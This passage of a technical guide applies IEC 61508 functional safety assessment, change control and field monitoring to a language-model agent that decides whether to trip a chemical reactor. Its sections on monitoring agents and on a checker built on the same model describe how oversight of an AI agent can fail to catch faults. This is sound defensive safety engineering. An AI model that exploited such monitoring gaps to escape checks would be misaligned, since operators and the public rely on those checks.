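For a SIL 2 function like the reactor's, IEC 61508 allows one independent person to carry out the assessment in straightforward cases. New technology such as an agent requires an independent department, and parts of the assessment may need an outside organisation. A larger problem is that even independent assessors may never see how the supplier trained the model. AI tools can help with some of the assessment, but a tool that runs on the same model as the agent is poorly suited to assessing that agent.

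### Four activities

The standard requires functional safety audits as well as verification, validation and functional safety assessment. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains that an audit checks whether people follow the safety procedures and whether the procedures work, but does not judge whether the system is safe. A team could store every prompt version as its procedure requires and still have an agent that misses trips.

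| Activity | Question | Who might do it for the reactor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the output of each phase match its inputs? | A second engineer, who compares the loop program with its design |
| Validation | Does the finished system meet its safety requirements? | A test team that did not write the prompt |
| Audit | Do people follow the procedures, and do the procedures work? | The owner's quality department |
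| Assessment | Does the system achieve functional safety? | Assessors from outside the project |

The assessment draws on the results of the other three. It goes further than validation because the assessors also ask whether the requirements are complete. For example, validation could confirm that the agent trips the reactor within two minutes, but an assessor would also ask whether two minutes is still the right limit for a richer mixture.

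According to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, the plant's owner keeps the final responsibility for all this work even after delegating it. The reactor's owner therefore cannot pass that responsibility to the language model's supplier.

IEC 61511 suggests assessments at five stages: after the safety requirements are specified, after design, before start-up, during operation, and at modification or decommissioning. The 61508 Association criticises operators who plan only the assessment before start-up, because its findings come too late to prevent rework. The first stage may be the most useful for the agent, because the assessors could find out, before the owner has paid for months of testing, whether the supplier will release the agent's training records.

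Lundteigen estimates that one or two people need a few days to prepare an assessment and one or two days for the visit. Assessing an agent would probably take much longer, since its test records alone could cover thousands of runs.

### The required independence

The standard distinguishes three levels of independence. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) defines an independent person as someone separate from the activities and direct responsibilities of the phase being assessed, and an independent department as one separate from the departments responsible for that phase. For the reactor, these could be an engineer from another unit and the company's central safety department.

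Under IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition, an in-house body can count as an independent organisation if it has the necessary skills and its management and other resources are separate from those of the main developers. But a small company may have to hire outsiders even to find one independent person.

The draft sets the minimum level in two tables. One grades the design and development of the safety system by SIL, and the other grades most of the remaining lifecycle phases by the consequences of a failure. Both follow the same pattern, so they fit into one table here:

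| Phases under assessment | Person | Person or department | Department or organisation | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, planning, installation, operation and later phases | A: minor injury | B: serious permanent injury or one death | C: several deaths | D: very many deaths |
| Design and development, including software | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

Yokogawa gives the same levels for SIL 1 to SIL 4 in the 2010 edition. If a system carries out several safety functions, the one with the highest SIL determines the level.

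Where the table offers two levels, five factors favour the stricter one: little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a novel design, novel technology and a lack of standardised features. All five apply to the reactor agent, so an independent department needs to assess its design. An independent person would probably be enough for the fixed trip rule.

If a burst vessel could kill several people, the hazard analysis falls under consequence C, and the same five factors point to an independent organisation to assess it. The owner would need a more independent assessor for the hazard analysis than for the agent's software, and might hire one outside company for both.

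Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) gives self-confirmation bias as a reason for these rules. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from strict independence rules, but the reason is sound. Engineers who have spent six months improving a prompt are likely to interpret a doubtful test result in the agent's favour. Intertek adds that many organisations discover gaps in independence only late in a project, when the intended assessors have become part of the delivery team.

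The two tables cover only the assessment, and the 1997 draft leaves the independence of verification to the standards of particular industries. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 for the third edition would add a mandatory Annex B with separate tables of minimum independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment together. It would also give audit its own clause. According to IEC, the machinery standard IEC 62061 already has requirements on the independence of software verification and validation.

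With the new annex, the owner would have to plan how independent the agent's testers must be, as well as its assessors. IEC's summary of the 2026 text also lists more detailed competence requirements, a change the 2025 draft did not list.

### Accept, accept with conditions, or reject

Assessors end an assessment by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. For the reactor, they might accept the fixed trip rule without conditions. They might give qualified acceptance to an agent that only reports suspect transmitters, on condition that it cannot disconnect them. They would have to reject the agent that decides the trip if the owner could not show that it meets its share of the SIL 2 target.

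A favourable recommendation does not bind the authorities. The Health and Safety Executive took part in the work on CASS but does not formally endorse it, and its inspectors may consider other factors when they judge whether software is safe.

### Obstacles to assessing an agent

The 1997 draft gives assessors access to everyone involved in the lifecycle and to all relevant information and equipment. A model supplier may refuse this access because the weights, training data and change history are trade secrets. The assessors then cannot find out whether the training data contained misleading statements about cooling systems, or which known faults the supplier left uncorrected.

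A model with published weights solves only part of this problem. The owner can store an exact copy and run any test on it, but the supplier may still keep the training data secret.

Competence is another obstacle. The 1997 draft calls for a more rigorous check of competence when a design is new. The 61508 Association expects the person accountable for an assessment to be an expert, and warns that people working outside their field often do not notice what they don't know. For example, an experienced process safety assessor might believe that a sampling temperature of 0 makes the agent's answers repeatable. A machine learning specialist might be impressed by an accuracy of 99.5% and overlook that the agent misses 5% of demands.

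Probably few people know both fields well, so the owner would need a mixed team. Its members would have to examine the important evidence together, because either specialist alone could make one of these mistakes.

The developers' tests can also mislead the assessors, most obviously if the prompt writers have seen the test cases. Even fresh tests are misleading if the team reports only its best attempt. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of the prompt, each of which fails on 0.39% of demands, exactly the limit for the reactor agent. Each version has a 5% chance of passing 767 new tests without a failure. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is:

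1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An assessor who sees only the successful test series would think the evidence for that version was strong. The assessor therefore needs the record of every attempt, including abandoned versions. A better safeguard is for the assessor to run their own secret tests once, on the final version.

### The evidence an assessor would request

The 61508 Association (2023) lists items that a project must keep under configuration control, so that everyone knows which version belongs to which result. These include the safety analysis, design documents, source code, test results, development tools and any pre-existing software used in the safety system. A purchased language model counts as pre-existing software. The list below applies these principles to the reactor agent, and its last column gives a suggested conclusion if an item is missing.

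| Evidence | Why the assessor needs it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements, with a link from each hazard to a requirement and a test | They define what the agent has to do | Reject, because there is nothing to judge the agent against |
| Exact versions of the weights, prompt, tools, settings and server software | The installed agent must be the one that passed the tests | Disregard the test results |
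| The supplier's records of training data, training methods and known faults | They show how the supplier avoided and corrected faults | Give no credit for disciplined development |
| Evidence that the test situations match real demands | A failure probability applies only to a stated operational profile | Accept no failure probability |
| A complete log of test runs, including failed and abandoned versions | It reveals selective reporting | Repeat the tests with secret cases |
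| Comparison of the simulator with plant records and hot-water trials | A wrong simulator gives wrong results | Use simulated runs only to find faults, not to support a failure probability |
| Response times on the installed server and valves | A correct command can come too late | Do not recommend start-up |
| Drawings and tests that show the agent cannot block or delay a conventional trip | They determine whether the agent is outside the safety function | Treat the agent as part of the safety function |
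| Records of the competence and independence of testers and reviewers | Unsuitable people may have missed faults | Have suitable people repeat the work |

The supplier's records and the evidence for the operational profile are the hardest to obtain. If both are missing, the assessors should reject an agent that decides the trip, because they cannot rely on how the supplier developed it or on its test results.

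The same gap matters less for an agent outside the safety function. If the drawings and tests show that the agent can't interfere with the conventional trip, the assessors could recommend qualified acceptance. The conditions might be a pessimistic assumption about how often the agent causes demands on the trip, and limits on the mixtures it may choose.

Completing the list would not guarantee acceptance either, because the assessors still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The 61508 Association reports that the most serious problems tend to be in areas that a project has not addressed at all, and a checklist written by the developers may leave out those areas.

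### Safety manuals

Owners already use many components without seeing how the supplier designed them. IEC 61508 makes this possible through safety manuals, which suppliers provide with components they claim comply with the standard. An annex to the draft of Part 2 covers these manuals (IEC, 2025).

The manual for a safety controller identifies the hardware and software versions and describes what the controller does, how it can fail and how often. It also gives the controller's systematic capability and the restrictions on its use. The owner can rely on these statements if an independent assessor has examined the supplier's evidence. Lundteigen describes a similar arrangement for development methods, in which manufacturers write manuals for their own methods and a third party often certifies that these meet the standard.

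Secrecy alone therefore does not rule out a purchased model. A supplier could show its records to an assessor in confidence and then publish a safety manual. But suppliers of general language models usually publish benchmark scores, such as how many programming tasks the model solves, along with safety test results and terms of use. These cannot show how often the model would miss a loss of cooling, because that also depends on the owner's prompt, tools and operator log.

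The owner could instead write a safety manual for the whole agent layer. The manual might require a particular model version, a cleared memory, a dedicated server and log entries in a fixed form. The owner would then have to provide the evidence that a component supplier normally provides, including evidence about the model's development that only the model's supplier has.

### Language models in risk analysis

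An assessor with thousands of test results and log entries to review might want to use AI. The 1997 draft allows tools in assessments but says they should be assessed too. Three studies give some idea of what language models can contribute.

In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) used ChatGPT to draft risk analyses for four kinds of machinery: motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and rotary printing presses. Safety experts reviewed the drafts, and ChatGPT revised them based on the feedback. After these rounds, all four analyses agreed completely with the reference results. ChatGPT also found additional scenarios. Average ratings in the evaluation were 4.95 out of 5 for time efficiency, 4.7 for accuracy and 4.8 for usability.

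The complete agreement came after the experts had corrected the drafts. It shows that the experts and ChatGPT together reached the right result, but not that ChatGPT could check an analysis without them. Four cases are also too few to estimate how often a serious hazard would go undetected.

*Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) tested a narrower task. Six models read descriptions of hazards and assigned the required performance level, the machinery standard's grade from a to e for how dependable a safety function must be. The grade depends on how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the danger. The researchers compared six ways of writing the prompt and repeated the tests five times. One set of descriptions used the standard's typical wording, and engineers wrote the other in their own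 words.

Prompts that contained the classification rules worked best. With them, the models were nearly perfectly accurate on the standard wording and remained reliable on the engineers' descriptions. They were also the only prompts with which the models reliably recognised the rare hazards that need the highest grade. Asking the models to reason freely step by step made the results less stable and took 2 to 10 times as long. The intermediate steps often departed from the standard's logic, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a model applied the rules correctly.

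Newer models may do better than the six in this study, which included Claude Opus, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The task is a bigger limitation, because once someone has determined the three ratings, a few lines of conventional code can look up the grade. An assessor's most important job is to notice a hazard that nobody has described, and a test that starts from a finished description cannot measure that.

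*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the STPA study mentioned earlier, examines a tool that drafts hazard analyses. It turns the hazards it identified into 29 rules for such tools. Of these, 21 cover the content of an analysis and 8 cover the software around the model. One rule forbids invented facts, and another requires a log of every model call. In a test with 20 adversarial prompts, the 21 content rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

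When two Claude models used the tool to analyse its own design, their output covered 18 of the 21 content rules and all 8 other rules. A weaker pair of models covered only 12 of the content rules and 3 of the others. These figures come from a program that searches the text for certain wording, so they do not show that the analysis was correct. The program's results also matched a language model's judgements of the same outputs only modestly (0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An early result that seemed to show full coverage did not hold when the researchers repeated the test under fixed settings.

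The tool's most useful feature for an assessor may be that a conventional program creates an entry for each of the four types of unsafe control action, for every command in the control structure. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it can't skip one. But the model also drafts the control structure. If it left out the reactor's maintenance department, the analysis would look complete but have no entries about pump switches.

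### A checker built on the same model

Suppose the owner uses the agent's own language model to draft the hazard analysis, and an outside assessor uses another copy of that model to review the draft. The assessor's company meets the requirement for an independent organisation, because the standard's levels of independence concern people, departments and management. But the two copies have the same weights and the same gaps in their training. Even different models often make the same errors, as the fault tree section showed.

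The draft might omit ten hazards, four through random slips and six because of gaps in the model's knowledge of standby pumps. An engineer who finds 80% of each kind would miss two. A second copy of the model might find 80% of the random slips but none of the other six, and so miss about seven. The assessment report would record an independent review in both cases.

The assessors should therefore ask which model produced or checked each piece of evidence, including test cases, simulated log entries and the judgement of whether the agent passed. A model from another supplier is somewhat less likely than the agent's own model to share the agent's mistakes, and a plant engineer, a conventional program or a physical measurement is less likely still.

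Assessors can still use an AI checker's findings as leads, but they should not treat a lack of findings as evidence that the analysis is complete. If the checker reports a missing hazard or a requirement without a test, a person can check the claim, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking it. But nobody can confirm a report that the analysis is complete without doing the search again.

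### What a certificate would cover

The studies of learned systems described earlier, including Huang and colleagues' work on a robot monitor, report no certificate for use in a safety function. But research projects are weak evidence about commercial products, and an owner may well meet suppliers who advertise certified AI.

IEC does not certify products. Independent certification bodies do this, and a manufacturer can also declare compliance itself. The CASS scheme lets manufacturers lodge such declarations with an appointed body, according to The 61508 Association. The owner should therefore check who issued a document as well as what it covers:

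- A certificate for the supplier's safety management concerns the way the company works. It does not show that any particular model is safe.
- A certificate for a processor can cover its hardware failures, but not the decisions of a model that runs on it.
- A certificate for a programmable controller does not cover the program that the owner loads into it. The 61508 Association has a separate assessment template for this program, and an agent's prompt and tools would need separate assessment for the same reason.
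- A certificate for a learned model in a stated function would be the most relevant. It would apply only to the version, inputs and operating conditions that the assessors examined.

Even the last kind would not give the reactor's safety function a SIL, because the owner would still need evidence for the complete chain of transmitters, agent, controller and valves.

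## What happens to the approval when the model, prompt or plant changes?

When the reactor agent or the plant changes, the owner has to work out which evidence behind the approval still holds and replace the rest. Evidence about the valves and the loop program often still holds. The tested failure probability no longer holds after a change of model or even a short edit to the prompt, because either can affect any of the agent's decisions. The examples below assume that assessors have accepted an agent that decides whether to trip the reactor, partly because it passed 767 tests without a failure.

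### The modification procedure

The assessment template of the 61508 Association sets out what IEC 61508 expects when someone wants to change safety software that is already in service:

1. Someone submits a request that gives the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect.
2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis. It identifies the affected software and documents, and the lifecycle phase to which the project must return.
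3. An authorised person approves the change.
4. Named staff with the necessary competence make the change, starting from that phase.
5. They verify the changed and affected parts again and run regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. They also revalidate the system to the extent that its SIL requires.

A change to the model, prompt or plant leads to a new functional safety assessment, since modification is one of the stages at which IEC 61511 suggests one. According to IEC (2026), the third edition will add requirements on regression testing.

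The impact analysis determines how much work the other steps involve. *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, by Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, notes that IEC 61508 requires this analysis but gives no guidance on how to do it. The paper advises starting with the records that link each requirement to its code, tests and documents, and warns that the analysis is extremely difficult and costly without them. Poor analyses have delayed products by months or years. For the agent, these links stop at the model, because an engineer can trace a requirement such as "trip within two minutes" to a sentence in the prompt but not to particular weights.

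*Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, an article from the control-system manufacturer ABB, extends the analysis to the risk reduction a plant expects from each protective layer. A change to an agent outside the safety function therefore also needs analysis, because it could increase the number of demands on that function.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 recommends writing a "model change protocol" during development. The protocol lists foreseeable triggers for change, such as scheduled updates, anomalies in service and outdated requirements, and the response to each. This advice comes from the annex on class I technology, but it is at least as useful for an agent.

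### Four changes to the reactor agent

The table shows how the procedure applies to four changes. The new tool lets the agent start the standby pump, and the new transmitters differ in type from the old ones.

| Change | Return to | Evidence that survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Software design | Hazard analysis, checks of permitted commands, simulator validation, valve tests | All tests of the agent's decisions, response times, supplier's records |
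| Edited prompt | Software requirements or design | As above, plus the supplier's records | All tests of the agent's decisions, response times |
| New tool | Hazard analysis | Valve tests, supplier's records, reviews of the unchanged tools | Hazard analysis, checks of permitted commands, the simulator's pump model, all tests of the agent's decisions, response times |
| New type of temperature transmitter | Hardware design | Code reviews, checks of permitted commands, valve tests, supplier's records | Hardware failure calculation, the simulator's transmitter model, tests of the agent's decisions with the new readings |

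The formal checks of permitted commands remain valid with a new model or prompt because they allow for any request the model might make. A new tool invalidates them. Adding a seventh kind of request raises the number of possible sequences in the earlier example from about 1.9 million to 4.1 million, which a computer can still check. The hazard analysis takes more thought because it must cover new errors, such as the agent starting the pump against a shut outlet valve and concluding that cooling has been restored. The prompt also describes each tool, so adding one can change the model's decisions even when the model never uses it.

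Replacing a transmitter with an identical one is normally maintenance, not modification, but a different type may behave differently. If all three new transmitters read 2 °C too low, the fixed rule would trip at a true temperature of 112 °C. With the temperature rising at 0.5 °C a second, the trip would be 4 seconds late, and engineers can compare that delay with the available margin. They cannot calculate the effect on the agent's decisions in this way. But if the loop program corrects the offset before the readings reach the model, and tests confirm the correction, much of the old evidence may still apply.

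Changes are much easier to manage if a conventional function decides when to trip. Its calculated failure probability of 0.0061 remains valid after the model or prompt changes, provided the agent still cannot block the trip or create conditions that the function was not designed for. The owner would have to reassess how often the agent causes demands on the function, because any operating record of this comes from the old version.

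### One line of code and one line of prompt

Suppose an engineer lowers the trip point in the fixed rule from 110 °C to 108 °C. Software tools can find every instruction that uses this number. The engineer can show that the code for the valves does not depend on it, retest the trip at the new temperature and keep the other test results. Some one-line code edits have wider effects, such as overwriting memory that other functions use, but engineers have established methods of looking for these.

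Someone might add "Do not mention routine pump switches in your reports" to the agent's prompt to shorten the reports. The model processes the whole prompt each time it runs, including when it decides whether to trip. The new sentence might therefore reduce the influence of pump switches on that decision during a loss of cooling. Nobody can rule this out by reading the prompt or the weights, so the impact analysis has to list every decision as potentially affected.

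Regression tests can show that an edit has made the agent worse, but a modest set can't show that the agent still meets its failure probability limit of 0.39%. If the new version passes 200 regression tests, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure probability is below about 1.5%. The team can't add the 767 earlier passes, because test results can be combined this way only if the software stays the same.

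Repeating the full count takes 26 hours of simulation. Finding new situations is harder, because the prompt writers may have seen the old ones. With one edit a month, the team would need 9,204 unseen situations a year. Simulating them would take 13 days, but writing that many realistic log entries would take far longer.

One could object that such a strict rule discourages the owner from correcting known faults. Myklebust and colleagues also remind engineers that doing nothing carries risks. The owner can reduce the conflict in three ways:

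- Collect minor edits and validate them together.
- Return to the fixed trip rule while a serious fault awaits correction.
- Write reports with a separate prompt, in a separate run of the model whose output never reaches the trip decision. An edit to the report prompt then leaves the evidence for the trip intact.

### Prompts, documents and notes as configuration data

Conventional safety software often reads settings, such as trip points and valve times, from a file. Engineers call these settings configuration data and control them as carefully as code. In the standard, a data-driven system is one whose behaviour depends largely on such data. Annex J of IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 is devoted to these systems and covers minimal configurable parameters and comprehensive configurability separately. The agent layer resembles a system with comprehensive configurability, because its prompt can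 change almost everything it does.

The annex offers guidance and not requirements, and the draft leaves AI to other documents. Applying it to prompts is therefore an analogy, but a reasonable one. The owner would put these items under version control:

- the prompt and the descriptions of the tools
- documents that the loop program looks up and adds to the prompt, such as a maintenance manual
- notes that the agent has stored
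- the sampling temperature, the limit on rounds and similar settings.

Under the 61508 Association's template, a specification should also state the permitted range and authorised combinations of configuration data, and protect the data from corruption and unauthorised changes. A trip point can have a permitted range, for example 105 to 110 °C, but there is no scale for measuring how far apart two prompts are. The nearest equivalent for a prompt is a list of approved texts. The loop program could calculate the prompt's checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if any character does, and start the agent only if it matches the checksum of an approved text. Otherwise, the fixed rule would need to take over.

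Authorising each combination of versions matters as much as approving each part. With four versions each of the model, the prompt and the manual, there are 64 combinations, and the team may have tested only three. A technician who installs the latest manual could create an untested combination of approved parts.

Stored notes are the hardest item to reconcile with the procedure because each note the agent saves changes the data behind its later decisions without anyone requesting, analysing or approving the change. This is another reason to clear the memory after every episode or make the notes read-only. The operator log, by contrast, is a live input, like a temperature, and the owner can control only its format.

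### Hosted models and frozen copies

A hosted model runs on the supplier's servers, so the supplier can change the weights or the server software without a request from the plant. The owner would then do the impact analysis after the change, if they noticed it at all. Under the 61508 Association's template, the owner should also be able to rebuild earlier versions and should keep master copies for as long as the software is in service. An owner who can only reach the model over the internet can do neither. A contract that fixes the version helps, but the reactor may run for 30 years, and the supplier may withdraw the version long before then.

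The owner could send the hosted model a set of test questions every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. This would reveal some changes, but up to a day late, and a loss of cooling could occur in the meantime. The test could also miss a change that affects only rare situations.

A frozen copy of the model on the plant's server prevents unannounced changes and lets the owner restore the approved version. It does not correct the model's existing faults or give the owner access to training records that the supplier keeps secret. The server will also need security updates and new hardware, and each requires an impact analysis because it may alter the model's numerical results. A frozen model also cannot adapt when the plant changes.

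### Drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change that makes a model's training or testing less representative of its current use. TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds.

Data drift is a change in the inputs. One example in TR 5469 is a replacement sensor with a different bias, like the transmitters that read 2 °C too low. Engineers can check for data drift by comparing current readings and log entries with those used in the tests.

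In concept drift, the correct response to the same inputs changes. Suppose the reactor reaches 100 °C 40 seconds after a loss of cooling, and the standby pump should start 40 seconds later. If the valves take 20 seconds to open, the agent can wait for the pump and still trip in time if the pump fails to start. If the quench valve has become stiff and takes 45 seconds, waiting for a pump that fails to start means the valve opens 125 seconds after the loss of cooling, which is too late. The temperatures and log entries are the same, but the agent now has to trip immediately. The fixed rule trips 60 seconds after the loss of cooling, so the stiff valve is open at 105 seconds, which is still in time.

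TR 5469 defines concept drift as accompanied by a change in the inputs, but its example is a machine that runs faster than the model assumes while the inputs stay the same. For the reactor, the example is more helpful than the definition, because monitoring the agent's inputs would never reveal the stiff valve. Timing the valve at its regular test would reveal it.

Retraining can correct drift, but the retrained model is a new version and has to go through the modification procedure. TR 5469 adds that engineers must know when an update is safe and how to detect one that has failed. For the reactor, the obvious time to update is during a shutdown, when the vessel is empty.

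### What to record in operation

TR 5469 recommends monitoring the system in the field to check whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold, and using reported incidents to extend the tests. The plan below does both for the reactor. Its thresholds are assumed values, and the supervision function is the 60-second timer proposed earlier.

| Event | What to record | Threshold | Action |
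|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Cause, readings, log entries, complete prompt, valve positions and times | Second demand within two years | Review the assumed demand rate |
| Missed or late trip | The same | First case | Return to the fixed rule and investigate |
| Near miss, such as a pump failure that operators correct in time | Inputs and the agent's decision | Every case | Replay it in the simulator and add variations to the tests |
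| Operator override | The operator's reason and the agent's intended action | First manual trip while the agent was waiting | Return to the fixed rule until engineers know whether the agent would have tripped in time |
| Disagreement with the supervision function | Both decisions and the measured coolant flow | First trip by the timer | Treat it as a missed trip |
| Unnecessary trip | Readings and the agent's explanation | Third case in a year | Review the prompt and the transmitters |

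The first threshold follows from the assumed rate of one demand in ten years. If that rate is correct, the chance of two or more demands in two years is slightly below 2%, so a second demand in that period is a good reason to doubt the rate. The thresholds for missed trips are stricter because a single missed trip may expose a fault that will recur.

Statistical alarms are less suitable for such events. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* mostly flags a measurement that is more than two standard deviations worse than its average. If the values follow a normal distribution, this happens by chance about 2.3% of the time. With 20 measurements checked daily, the reactor's staff would get about 170 false alarms a year. A limit of three standard deviations would reduce this to about ten.

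### Defects that hide other errors

The same paper describes a test of monitoring on an agent system that checked financial documents. The researchers created document sets for 120 fictional companies, then copied 100 of the sets and inserted one error into each copy, which gave 220 runs. The system had two known defects in how its parts were connected. It treated every document as an invoice, and the part meant to compare documents received nothing to compare.

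The monitors could not distinguish runs with inserted errors from those without. The first defect alone produced about 46 warnings per run, whether or not the documents contained an error. Something similar could happen at the reactor if a faulty tool reported "no reply" for every pump. The agent's decisions might look consistent from week to week, but nobody could tell from the records how it would respond to a real pump failure. The researchers conclude that monitoring should start early, because its first use is to find such defects.

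They also sorted the warnings into four levels of severity. The most severe level stops automated processing, and the second requires human review before anyone relies on the result. Of 10,453 warnings, 243 went to people and the rest to automatic tracking. But 220 of the 243 came from hidden files that the simulator had counted as documents, so only 23 reflected the system's behaviour. The study covers one deliberately imperfect system and no physical process. Its proposed later stages, in which monitoring detects individual errors and then tracks reliability, remain untested. The study supports checking the monitoring data for connection faults first, but offers no thresholds for a plant.

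### Why field data accumulate slowly

Even perfect records would contain few real demands. Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a refinery heater for which the analysts expected a demand on one safety function about every 30 years. The reactor should have about three demands in 30 years. An agent that failed on 10% of demands, 25 times the permitted share, would have a 73% chance of handling all three correctly. A clean record over the plant's whole life would therefore be weak evidence that the agent met its target.

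Updates make the problem worse. If the owner installed a new model version every year, about nine in ten versions would be replaced before a real loss of cooling occurred.

Near misses accumulate faster, but at two a month it would still take 32 years to collect 767 with the same version. Operators have also, by definition, corrected these events before the reactor needed a trip. Near misses are mainly useful for showing the test team situations it had not imagined. Most of the evidence for each new version would still have to come from simulation.
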